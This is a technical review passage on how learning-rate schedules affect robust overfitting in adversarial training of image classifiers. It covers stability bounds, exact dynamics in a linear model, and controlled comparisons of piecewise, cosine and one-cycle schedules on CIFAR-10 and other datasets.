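Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues covers SGD with random batches. It takes T updates at a constant rate of 1/(β√T) and limits how often the gradient can be longer than kεM. For large T and any k of at least 2, they give the limit as

$$P\big(\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_t)\| > k\,\varepsilon M\big) < \frac{4}{k^2-2k+4}$$

The last step of the proof seems to contain an algebra error, since the preceding line rearranges to 4/(k − 2)². The corrected bound is informative only when k is above 4. At k = 10 it is 6.3% instead of 4.8%, so the conclusion is much the same. In ordinary training ε is zero, and the result implies that gradients shrink to zero. In adversarial training it implies only that very large gradients are rare, even though the rate goes to zero as T grows. An upper bound can't prove that gradients persist, but the one-weight example shows that they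 can.

Liu and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with different adversarial budgets and recorded gradients during the first and last 2,000 updates. Early in training, larger budgets gave smaller gradients, and the weights were slow to leave their starting region. By the end, gradients were almost zero in ordinary training, but in adversarial training they were larger for larger budgets. These gradients persisted even though piecewise decay had cut the learning rate to 0.001. Kinks in the loss may not be the whole reason, because a network that still misclassifies many attacked training images will have sizeable gradients on a smooth loss too.

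They also estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and found that these rose with the budget. The overall scale of the loss can't explain the rise, since the average loss at random weights was between 2.303 and 2.307 for every budget.

A further test linked this curvature to the attack by comparing the perturbations that PGD found after the trained weights were moved equal distances in opposite directions. The two perturbations were nearly identical along a random direction but much less alike along the sharpest direction, as we would expect if jumps in the perturbations cause the curvature. The comparison is not clean, though, because moving along the sharpest direction also reduced robust accuracy considerably, while moving along the random one left it unchanged.

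Liu and colleagues report that tuning the learning rate did not make adversarial training easier to optimise. In one experiment on handwritten digits, with a perturbation budget of 0.4, they raised the learning rate linearly from zero over the first ten epochs and then held it constant. With a final rate of 0.0001, the networks were less robust than ones trained with an attack that was gradually strengthened. Their periodic adversarial scheduling is based on this gradual strengthening. With final rates of 0.0003 and 0.001, some runs did well and others failed to converge.

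Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, measured how gradients change when the learning rate falls. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on photographs of house numbers for 100 epochs, cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 75. They tracked the average length of the per-example gradients and their variance across examples. Both were higher in adversarial training than in ordinary training. After the cut, both fell sharply in ordinary training, but in adversarial training the average length grew and the variance rose steeply.

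The one-weight example can explain why gradients stay the same after a learning-rate cut, but not why they grow. For them to grow, the weights must have reached a region where the gradients of individual examples are longer and point in more varied directions. Dabouei and colleagues argue that standard SGD with momentum is poorly suited to adversarial training because its convergence guarantee weakens as gradient variance rises. They cap the length of each example's gradient, which is like lowering the learning rate for the examples with the longest gradients. They report that this raises robust accuracy and reduces robust overfitting.

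### Stability bounds and the sum of the learning rates

Robust overfitting is a widening gap between training and test performance, so a theory of optimisation alone can't explain it. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) analyses the gap using uniform stability. Training is uniformly stable if two datasets that differ in a single example produce models with nearly the same loss on every input. No single example then has much influence, so the expected gap between training and test loss must be small.

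The proof tracks the distance between the two sets of weights. On a smooth convex loss, a step on the same example never increases this distance if the rate is at most 1/β. If the loss has a kink, a step can increase it. In the one-weight example with a budget of 1.2 and a rate of 0.1, one step takes two runs from 0.001 and −0.001 to about −0.109 and 0.009, so the distance grows from 0.002 to 0.118.

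In general, a step on a shared example adds at most 2εMη to the distance. With n training examples, the differing example comes up with probability 1/n, and it then adds at most 2Gη, where G is the greatest possible length of a gradient. Adding these up over all T updates, and multiplying by G to turn distance into loss, gives

$$\text{generalisation gap} \le G\left(2\varepsilon M+\frac{2G}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

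When ε is zero, the bound reduces to the known bound for ordinary training, which is small when n is large. The adversarial term doesn't depend on n. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) points out that the bound therefore grows with the length of training even with unlimited data.

The bound depends on the learning rates only through their sum, so their order makes no difference. For Rice and colleagues' schedules, the bound is therefore nearly the same for piecewise and cosine decay, and almost twice as large for one-cycle.

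Xiao and colleagues nevertheless count one-cycle among the techniques that promote stability. They note that its learning rates add up to the same total as a constant rate at half its peak, and they describe it as a form of early stopping because it usually needs fewer updates. This is reasonable for short runs. In their own one-cycle runs, however, the rate rose for 80 epochs and fell for 120, so these runs were no shorter than the piecewise ones.

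If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere, the theorem's bound no longer contains the sum, so the schedule doesn't affect it. In the convex case, averaging the weights over the whole run instead of keeping the last ones halves the bound.

### Can the bound explain overfitting that starts when the rate falls?

Xiao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 10/255, using a fixed learning rate of 0.01, piecewise decay and one-cycle. Robust test accuracy declined late in training even at the fixed rate, so robust overfitting doesn't require a falling learning rate. The decline was faster with larger budgets, which is consistent with the bound's dependence on ε, but a larger budget also makes the task harder, which could have the same effect.

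The bound fits the timing of robust overfitting much less well. With piecewise decay, robust test accuracy began to decline at around epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. By then the learning rates summed over epochs had reached 10, out of a final 10.55. So about 95% of the bound's growth comes before robust overfitting begins. During the overfitting, the bound grows only a tenth, and later a hundredth, as fast as before.

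Including the training error doesn't fix this. For a constant rate, Xiao and colleagues add a standard bound on how far training is from the optimum and work out the best time to stop:

$$\eta\,T^* = \frac{D}{\sqrt{G\,(2\varepsilon M+2G/n)}}$$

D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The right-hand side doesn't contain η, so a rate ten times lower should delay overfitting tenfold. If the fixed-rate runs lasted 200 epochs like the others, their learning rates, summed over epochs, came to only 2. Piecewise decay passes that total at epoch 20, about 80 epochs before its test accuracy starts to fall, so something other than the sum must affect overfitting.

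The theory might still hold if M can vary. The bound uses one worst-case value of M for all possible weights, but Xiao and colleagues suggest looking at the local value instead. The two runs would then drift apart at a speed proportional to the learning rate times the local M. For them to drift apart faster after the first learning-rate drop than before it, the local M would have to rise more than tenfold. Dabouei and colleagues found that gradient variance between examples grows, which makes some rise plausible, but this variance doesn't measure M.

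A large bound also doesn't prove that the gap is large, because the bound is only an upper limit. Xiao and colleagues do prove a lower limit on the distance between the two sets of weights. They construct a loss on which that distance is at least proportional to ε√T. But two sets of weights can be far apart and still perform equally well on test data, so the lower limit doesn't prove a large gap either.

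The assumptions are also restrictive. The convex theorem requires a learning rate η of at most 1/β. In Cohen and colleagues' full-batch experiments, sharpness hovered around 2/η, so the rate was about twice that limit. The version for non-convex losses requires a rate of at most 1/(βt) at update t. That limit falls by a factor of 78,000 over 78,000 updates, while piecewise decay lowers the rate by only a factor of 100.

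*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) refines the bound to account for the data distribution. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, prove that the error bound also grows with the budget and the number of steps when a network of machines trains a convex model together. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* provides the most direct evidence that kinks contribute to robust overfitting. It reports that an algorithm based on a smoothed version of the loss, called its Moreau envelope, reduced robust overfitting in practice, though smoothing may well have altered training in other ways too.

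### Exact dynamics in a linear model

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, calculates the effect of the learning rate rather than bounding it, but for a much simpler model, whose output depends on the input x only through a single weighted sum θ·x. The inputs come from one or two Gaussian distributions, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε. SGD uses each example once, with the attack solved exactly. When the number of dimensions d is large, random differences between runs nearly disappear, and the risk (the expected loss on new data) follows a deterministic curve. The error in this approximation shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d, and the theory doesn't require a small learning rate.

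The clearest results are for least squares with a single Gaussian, where the target for each input is θ*·x for some fixed θ*. The attacker can shift the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖ in either direction. If R is the standard risk, the adversarial risk is

$$R_{adv} = R + \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\|\theta\|\sqrt{2R} + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2$$

Training then follows a stochastic differential equation, in which one unit of time stands for d updates:

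$$d\theta = -\eta_{eff}\,\big(\nabla R(\theta)+\lambda_{eff}\,\theta\big)\,dt + \eta\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{d}\,R_{adv}\,K}\;dB_t$$

K is the covariance matrix of the inputs and B is Brownian motion, which supplies the random noise. The remaining quantities depend on q, the length of the weights relative to the size of the errors:

$$q=\frac{\|\theta\|}{\sqrt{2R}},\qquad \eta_{eff}=\eta\left(1+\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,q\right),\qquad \lambda_{eff}=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/q}{1+\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\;q}$$

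Apart from the noise, this is ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared length of the weights), except that the learning rate and the penalty both change during training. For example, with a budget of 0.5 and weights of length 1, the effective learning rate rises from 1.4η to 5η as the standard risk falls from 0.5 to 0.005, even if the trainer holds η constant. Over the same range, the penalty falls from 0.46 to 0.06.

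Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees steady progress towards the weights with the lowest adversarial risk. For ordinary least squares without label noise, a constant rate does guarantee it, because the gradient noise vanishes along with the errors. Singh and colleagues found that constant rates work best in this setting. Under attack, every example still has a nonzero loss at the optimum, so the noise persists and the rate has to fall.

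Sabelli also derives two ideal schedules. The Polyak step size reduces the distance to the optimum as much as possible at each moment, and exact line search reduces the adversarial risk as much as possible. Neither is usable in practice, since both require knowing θ* and the data distribution, but they indicate what a good schedule looks like. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, exact line search gives

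$$\eta = 1-\frac{\Phi_{min}}{\Phi},\qquad \Phi = R+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{eff}\|\theta\|^2$$

where Φ_min is the lowest value that Φ could take with the current penalty. Without an attacker or label noise, Φ_min is zero and the ideal rate is constant at 1. With an attacker, the ideal rate falls to zero as training approaches the optimum. When the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, exact line search can choose far lower rates than Polyak, though larger budgets reduce this difference.

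### Trading standard risk against adversarial risk

Sabelli's main theorems do not show that a trainer can use the schedule to trade one risk against the other. The nearest result concerns constant rates. If q converges during training, its limit solves an equation that contains η, so both final risks depend on the rate. As the rate goes to zero, the solution approaches the weights with the lowest adversarial risk. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, these weights are θ* when the budget is below 0.80, a shrunken version of θ* when it is between 0.80 and 1.25, and zero when it is above 1.25.

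Solving the equation for equal variance and a θ* of length 1 gives the following final risks.

| Budget | Constant rate | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | near zero | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | near zero | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 1.2 | near zero | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The higher learning rate increases both standard and adversarial risk at the two smaller budgets. At a budget of 1.2, it lowers standard risk but raises adversarial risk. The noise from the higher rate keeps the weight norm large, which weakens the effective penalty from about 11 to 1.8 and lets the model fit the data better.

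Even then, in this model it is better to let the learning rate fall and adjust the attack budget. Training against a slightly smaller budget of about 1.09, at a rate near zero, gives the same standard risk of 0.25 and an adversarial risk of only 0.51, measured at the original budget of 1.2. The rates don't translate to neural networks, since ordinary least squares is stable here at any constant rate below 2.

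### What linear and convex models leave out

In Sabelli's model, SGD uses each example only once, so there is no training set to memorise and robust overfitting can't occur. The stability bound allows repeated examples, but its main form assumes a convex loss. Such a loss has no separate valleys, so it can't represent the "explore" half of "explore, then settle", in which a high early rate leads training to a better valley.

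Linear models also make the attacker's problem unrealistically easy. With an ℓ2 budget, the worst perturbation always points along θ or directly away from it, and a formula gives it exactly. Attacking a deep network requires an approximate search, which can fail. One-step adversarial training can then suffer catastrophic overfitting, which cannot happen when the attack is exact. The learning-rate schedule may influence whether this overfitting occurs.

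In least squares, the curvature of the standard risk is the covariance matrix K, which depends on the data and not on the weights. Lowering the learning rate can increase sharpness in Cohen and colleagues' networks, but it can't change K, so Sabelli's equations leave out any effect of the schedule that works through sharpness.

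## Controlled comparisons of schedules in full-length adversarial training

Convex and linear models can't show exactly how the schedule affects a deep network, but experiments can provide better evidence. The cleanest design is to train the same network several times, changing only the learning-rate schedule, and track robust accuracy throughout each run. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10 and report a single run per setting, so differences of half a percentage point mean little, but some of the differences are much larger.

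### Five schedules on the same network

Rice and colleagues trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They compared piecewise decay with linear decay, cosine decay, the one-cycle schedule and the 500-epoch staircase. Piecewise decay reached 53.3% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint, and none of the other four matched it. They published the other results only as curves, so the exact gaps are hard to determine.

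Their explanation is that when the rate drops tenfold at epoch 100, robust test accuracy jumps almost at once, before robust overfitting has done much damage. A smoother schedule spreads the same improvement over many epochs, and overfitting sets in before the improvement is complete, so accuracy peaks at a lower value.

With linear decay, cosine decay and the staircase, robust accuracy peaked well before the end of training and then declined. In the one-cycle run, robust accuracy improved once while the learning rate was rising and again while it was falling, and each time robust overfitting eventually stopped the improvement. The best one-cycle checkpoint came near the end of the run. This fits the flatness argument's prediction that overfitting should start late under one-cycle, although the experiment didn't measure sharpness.

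When Rice and colleagues stretched the one-cycle schedule to 300 epochs, both the best and the final checkpoint became less robust, so the length of the cycle matters as well as its shape. With one-step FGSM training, they found that a 50-epoch cycle could end with robust accuracy close to the best it reached during training.

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) also tested cosine and linear decay and found severe robust overfitting after epoch 130 with both. In Rice and colleagues' versions of these schedules, the rate at epoch 130 is about 0.027 for cosine and 0.046 for linear decay. If the later experiments used the same versions, robust overfitting can occur without a tenfold drop in the rate, whether sudden or gradual.

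The sweep has several weaknesses as a test of which shape is best:

- Rice and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. The error margins in their tables describe variation over the last five epochs of a single run.
- They chose each best checkpoint by its robust accuracy on the test set. This probably matters little, since validation images gave almost the same result with piecewise decay.
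- They tried only one peak rate for the one-cycle schedule.
- They measured robustness with ten-step PGD, which could rank schedules differently from AutoAttack.

Weight decay also confounds the one-cycle comparison. In SGD, weight decay shrinks the weights at each update by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay setting. The one-cycle rates add up to almost twice the piecewise total, so with the same setting, the one-cycle run applied almost twice as much weight decay. A lower setting might have suited the one-cycle run better.

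### Tuning the cut

After finding that piecewise decay did best, Rice and colleagues tuned it by separately varying the epoch of the first learning-rate cut, the rate before it and the rate after it. They left out the second cut and the 50 epochs after it because most of the overfitting happens soon after the first cut.

| Setting changed | Value | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (0.1 cut to 0.01 at epoch 100) | – | 53.3% |
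| Epoch of the cut | 60 | 52.6% |
| | 70 | 52.7% |
| | 80 | 53.1% |
| | 90 | 52.7% |
| Rate before the cut | 0.06 | 52.6% |
| | 0.08 | 53.3% |
| | 0.3 | 51.3% |
| | 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Rate after the cut | 0.006 | 54.0% |
| | 0.008 | 53.9% |
| | 0.03 | 52.2% |
| | 0.05 | 50.7% |

The epoch at which the learning rate is cut makes little difference. Cutting at epoch 90 gave a lower result than cutting at 80 or 100 for no obvious reason, so differences of about 0.4 points are probably noise. The gain from lowering the later rate to 0.006 is small by that standard. It is 0.5 points according to the paper's text, but 0.7 when calculated from its table.

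The trend across learning rates used after the cut is more convincing than any single comparison. The best robust accuracy rises with each reduction in this rate from 0.05 to 0.006, by 3.3 points in total. Most of the gain comes from lowering the rate to 0.01, and going lower adds little. We would expect this pattern from the settling argument.

High starting rates worsened the results. The runs that started at 0.3 and 0.5 had the largest rate cuts, by factors of 30 and 50, but produced two of the three lowest results, so a larger cut is not better in itself. These runs are also evidence against the idea that a larger early rate makes a network more robust by regularising it, at least with this batch size and weight decay.

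Robust accuracy in the table ranges from 49.0% to 54.0%, so a badly chosen piecewise schedule could easily do worse than a well-chosen cosine one. The standard piecewise settings are within a point of the best that Rice and colleagues found, but nobody knows how close the standard settings for the other four schedules are to their best. The sweep is good evidence that the usual piecewise schedule beats the usual alternatives at the best checkpoint, but weaker evidence that a sudden cut in the learning rate is inherently better.

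### How much robustness the final checkpoint loses

Rice and colleagues measured the gap between the best and final checkpoints on four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. They used a larger Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and averaged the final figures over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget (ℓ∞) | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
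| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The conference version of Rice and colleagues' paper gives the same figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With ℓ2 budgets, the losses on the three smaller datasets were lower, at 1.2, 2.7 and 5.7 points, but the loss on ImageNet was 31.8 points.

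The ImageNet figures warrant some caution. Rice and colleagues continued training two published networks rather than training new ones from scratch. In the ℓ∞ case, robust accuracy varied by about nine points over the last five epochs. Clean accuracy also fell, from 63.0% to an average of 49.5%, whereas on the other three datasets it rose slightly between the best and final checkpoints. The problem on ImageNet therefore seems to be more general than a loss of robustness.

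Robust overfitting also occurs in larger networks. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network raised robust accuracy to 58.2% at the best checkpoint and 51.2% at the final one, which is still a loss of 7.0 points. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) reports a large drop in robust accuracy after the first learning-rate cut for both a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports that robust overfitting affects correctly classified images as well as misclassified ones.

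Overfitting can start without a cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained on SVHN with a starting rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, robust accuracy began falling before the first scheduled cut, and after only nine epochs with the ℓ2 budget. They suggest that overfitting starts once the rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs were below it from the beginning. This would also explain why Xiao and colleagues saw a decline on CIFAR-10 at a fixed rate of 0.01.

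One of the ImageNet runs also supports the idea. After at least ten epochs at a rate of 0.01, continuing at that rate changed little, and the network's robustness collapsed only after Rice and colleagues cut the rate to 0.001. The threshold is unlikely to be the same for every dataset, though. On CIFAR-10, any threshold must be fairly high, because they report overfitting in all their tuning runs, including the one whose rate stayed at 0.05 after the cut.

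### Early stopping and its rivals

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that performs best on validation images. Rice and colleagues compared it with several standard ways of reducing overfitting, using the ResNet-18 and piecewise decay. Early stopping alone gave 53.1%.

None of the alternatives did as well at the final checkpoint. Cutout, which hides a square patch of each training image, ended at 51.2%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, ended at 50.9%, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights ended at 47.0%. At their best checkpoints, cutout reached 53.3% and mixup 53.7%, about the same as ordinary adversarial training. These methods mostly reduced the later loss of robustness without raising the peak.

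Adding 500,000 images labeled by another classifier did raise peak robust accuracy, to 59.8% at the best checkpoint. The final figure averaged only 52.9%, but here the cause was mostly noise. Robust accuracy varied by almost ten points even after training had converged, with no clear downward trend. Early stopping therefore helped for a different reason, by picking a good epoch from a noisy series.

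Shortening the schedule can work as a hidden form of early stopping. By default, TRADES cuts the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90 and stops at epoch 100. Rice and colleagues compared this with cuts at 100 and 150 and a stop at 200, using both a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet. Every combination except the ResNet-18 with the shorter schedule showed clear robust overfitting. The longer schedule reached a slightly better best checkpoint, but it also revealed the full decline in robust accuracy, from 55.0% to 49.4% on the Wide ResNet. The public TRADES code stops even earlier, at epoch 76, one epoch after the first cut. In Rice and colleagues' reproduction, that checkpoint was the most robust of the first 100.

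### One-cycle and the squared loss under AutoAttack

Hong Liu (2023), who is not the lead author of the earlier work on gradient scattering, compared piecewise decay with one-cycle in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, using AutoAttack to measure robustness. The network was again a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a peak one-cycle learning rate of 0.2.

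The experiment also varied the loss. Adversarial training usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. The squared loss instead measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A rescaled version works directly on the logits:

$$L = k\,(f_y - M)^2 + \sum_{j \ne y} f_j^2$$

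Here f_y is the logit of the correct class, M is its target value and k is the weight on its error. The target for every other logit is zero. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss does not push the network to increase its confidence without limit.

| Loss | Piecewise, best | Piecewise, final | One-cycle, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 47.9% | 41.1% | 45.2% |
| Squared | 48.4% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
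| Rescaled squared | 45.5% | 42.0% | 48.6% |

The cross-entropy row comes closest to isolating the effect of the schedule. Without early stopping, one-cycle is 4.1 points more robust than piecewise decay, but the best piecewise checkpoint is 2.7 points more robust than one-cycle. Both differences are much larger than the expected variation between seeds. Ten-step PGD gives the same order, with 52.1% for the best piecewise checkpoint, 48.7% for one-cycle and 44.9% for the final piecewise checkpoint, so the stronger attack doesn't change Rice and colleagues' ranking of these two schedules.

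The stability bound is almost twice as large for one-cycle, so it doesn't predict this better final result. However, one-cycle didn't eliminate robust overfitting. With cross-entropy, the loss on attacked test images fell for most of the run but rose towards the end.

With either squared loss, it kept falling. Liu concluded that a robust model needs both the one-cycle schedule and a squared loss to converge well. With the ordinary squared loss, the one-cycle schedule brought the final checkpoint to 48.0%, about level with early-stopped cross-entropy training but below the 48.4% that the same loss reached with piecewise decay and early stopping. These results support a narrower claim, that the combination seems to substitute for early stopping, and they show no sign that it raises the peak.

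One-cycle seems to have a much larger benefit with the rescaled loss, reaching 48.6% against 45.5% for the best piecewise checkpoint. But the two runs differed in the size of the learning rate as well as the shape of the schedule. Gradients exploded at the usual starting rate of 0.1, so Liu started the piecewise run at 0.001, 200 times lower than the one-cycle peak. One-cycle could probably reach 0.2 without this problem because it starts at zero and rises gradually. A piecewise schedule with a similar gradual start would have tested this, and might have removed much of the gap.

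The measured benefit of the rescaled loss depends on the attack. Under the one-cycle schedule, it leads cross-entropy by 4.9 points against ten-step PGD and by 3.4 points against AutoAttack. About 30% of the apparent gain disappears under the stronger attack.

Data augmentation, like a squared loss, can reduce the final decline. With cross-entropy and piecewise decay, random erasing, which removes part of each training image much as cutout does, narrowed the gap between the best and final checkpoints from 6.8 points to 2.0. With one-cycle, cross-entropy and a stronger augmentation method called IDBH, the result fell only from 50.7% at the best checkpoint to 50.0% at the end. Liu gives no matching piecewise result for IDBH, so it is unclear how much one-cycle contributed to that improvement.

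The complete recipe, SimpleAT, combines the one-cycle schedule, the rescaled loss and IDBH. Its best checkpoint came at the end of training, with 51.5% robust accuracy, which weight averaging raised to 52.3%. These are good results for a ResNet-18, but they can't show how much the schedule contributes, because several other settings changed too.

### Warm-up, batch size and weight decay

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied how much such incidental settings affect robustness. They first collected the training settings of 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. Eighteen lowered the learning rate in steps, two used cosine decay and one used one-cycle. The starting or peak rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, and training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs. Many published studies comparing defences were therefore also comparing schedules, usually unintentionally.

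Pang and colleagues did not compare schedule shapes directly. Their standard run lasted 110 epochs, with an initial learning rate of 0.1 cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 105, and they kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy under PGD. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 53.6% under PGD and 48.5% under AutoAttack. These results are close to Rice and colleagues' 53.3% and Liu's 47.9% from 200-epoch runs, so the extra epochs after the first cut do not appear to improve the best checkpoint.

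The only part of the schedule they varied was warm-up, in which the learning rate rose linearly over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. On the ResNet-18, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.3%, 48.1% and 48.4% respectively, compared with 48.5% without warm-up. On a Wide ResNet, the three results were also lower than without warm-up, by at most 0.4 points. Although all six results were lower, each network's three runs were compared with the same baseline run, so an unusually good baseline run could make all three look worse.

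Pang and colleagues trained a TRADES model with five random seeds. The standard deviation in robust accuracy was 0.10 points with one budget and 0.24 with a nearly identical one. Given this noise, a full-point gain from a schedule is probably real, but the warm-up differences are too small to interpret.

The size of the learning rate relative to the batch mattered much more than warm-up. With the rate fixed at 0.1, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered the Wide ResNet's robust accuracy under PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%. Raising the rate in proportion, to 0.4, brought it back to 55.5%. Clean accuracy barely changed, at 86.3% with the lower rate and 86.5% with the higher one. Since every run lasted 110 epochs, larger batches also meant fewer updates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the higher rate helped by adding noise or just by increasing the total movement of the weights. Still,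 a schedule tuned for one batch size can give poor robustness with another, and the drop may not show up in clean accuracy.

Weight decay had a slightly larger effect. On the Wide ResNet, lowering it from 0.0005 to 0.0001 reduced robust accuracy from 56.6% to 49.5% under PGD and from 52.2% to 46.4% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. With less weight decay, the network learned faster at first, but robust overfitting began earlier.

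Cutting the learning rate earlier did not make up for weaker weight decay. Pang and colleagues moved the cuts to epochs 40 and 45, just before the networks with weaker weight decay began to overfit. Those networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one with a weight decay of 0.0005 but remained less robust. Because robustness is so sensitive to weight decay, the weight decay confound in the one-cycle comparison is also harder to dismiss.

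Rice and colleagues probably used SGD for every schedule in their CIFAR-10 sweep, although Pang and colleagues write that the cyclic schedule was run with Adam. Rice and colleagues describe using SGD on CIFAR-10, and their one-cycle peak learning rate of 0.2 is 2,000 times the rate at which Pang and colleagues ran Adam. Using Adam for only one schedule would be a serious flaw, because switching from SGD to Adam with piecewise decay lowered the ResNet-18's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 44.0%.

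### Leaving the low-rate stage quickly

If a sudden cut in the learning rate raises robust accuracy and a long stretch at a low rate then lowers it, one compromise is to reduce the rate quickly until training effectively stops. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used such a schedule for TRADES, holding the rate at 0.1 for 75 epochs and then halving it every epoch until epoch 100.

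The rate drops below 0.01 within four epochs and below 0.001 within seven, after which the weights hardly change. The original TRADES schedule stays at 0.01 for 15 epochs and at 0.001 for ten. The rates for all epochs at 0.01 or below sum to 0.16 in the original schedule and about 0.0125 in the new one. Wu and colleagues describe their schedule as basically an early-stopped version of the original.

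They report that it worked better than stepwise or cosine decay when training on CIFAR-10 alone. When they added 500,000 unlabelled images, robust overfitting was much less severe and cosine decay worked best. They give no figures for either comparison, although they repeated their main experiments three times and could have shown whether the differences exceeded the noise. In those experiments, the widest network's robust accuracy had a spread of about 0.1 to 0.8 points, depending on the setting. This measure of noise is less reassuring than the one from Pang and colleagues.

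The reversal is still plausible. With only 50,000 images, the network overfits during the low-rate stage, so keeping that stage short should help. With ten times as many images, there is less overfitting to avoid. The main problem in Rice and colleagues' run with extra images was noise between epochs, which lowering the rate slowly towards zero should reduce. The ranking of schedules on CIFAR-10 alone may therefore not hold for networks that train on much more data.

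In these experiments, the schedule mattered less than the TRADES parameter that controls how strongly training penalises changes in the network's predictions under attack. Raising this parameter from its usual value of 6 to 18, with the schedule unchanged, increased the widest network's robust accuracy under PGD from 54.2% to 56.4% but reduced its clean accuracy from 84.9% to 82.2%.

Researchers still differ in the schedules they choose. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses cosine decay without restarts and picks its checkpoint using 1,024 attacked validation images. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) starts with a learning rate of 0.1 and cuts it tenfold halfway through initial training and again at three quarters. It tests the network under attack after every epoch and keeps the best checkpoint. Neither paper relies on the schedule alone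 to prevent robust overfitting.

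## What happens inside training when the rate falls

To explain why robust overfitting so often follows a fall in the learning rate, several groups have tracked how steeply the loss rises around the current weights, how large the gradients are and which attacked images the network gets wrong as training proceeds. These measurements show what changes alongside robustness, but to find a cause, researchers also have to change something in training and see whether the overfitting changes too.

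### The loss around the weights

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, plotted how the adversarial loss changes as the weights move away from their trained values. They drew a random direction d and computed the loss at a series of distances a along it:

$$g(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+a\,d,\;x_i',\;y_i)$$

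They rescaled each part of d to match the size of the corresponding weights, which cancels the kind of rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used to make minima look sharp. They also ran a new PGD attack at every distance. Earlier studies had found no clear link between the landscape and robustness, but they had reused the perturbations found at the original weights, which underestimates the loss elsewhere.

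The main experiment trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual piecewise decay. Robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, just after the first learning-rate cut. Until then, robust accuracy was similar on training and test images, and the curves were flat. Afterwards, the gap widened as the curves steepened. By epoch 200, robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images. The same pattern appeared with two other architectures, on CIFAR-100, and with an ℓ2 budget.

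Sharpening and the gap are consistently correlated. Sharpening might cause the gap, or both might result from the network fitting its training images more closely.

### Is there a threshold rate?

Wu, Xia and Wang repeated the experiment with cosine decay and the one-cycle schedule, using the same formulas as Rice and colleagues. They split each run at the point where the gap between training and test robustness passed 10 points. This happened after about epoch 120 with cosine decay and about epoch 175 with one-cycle, and the landscape sharpened at about the same time. At those epochs, the formulas give learning rates of about 0.035 for cosine decay and 0.042 for one-cycle.

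The paper prints 0.34 and 0.16 instead, which appear to be mistakes. A cosine schedule that starts at 0.1 cannot reach 0.34, and the one-cycle rate falls to 0.16 at epoch 104. A misplaced decimal point would explain the cosine figure but not the one-cycle figure.

The calculated rates are close enough to suggest a threshold of about 0.04. The epochs are approximate, and an error of five would change the cosine rate by about 0.004 and the one-cycle rate by about 0.008, so the two rates could be equal. The piecewise run is consistent with any threshold between 0.01 and 0.1.

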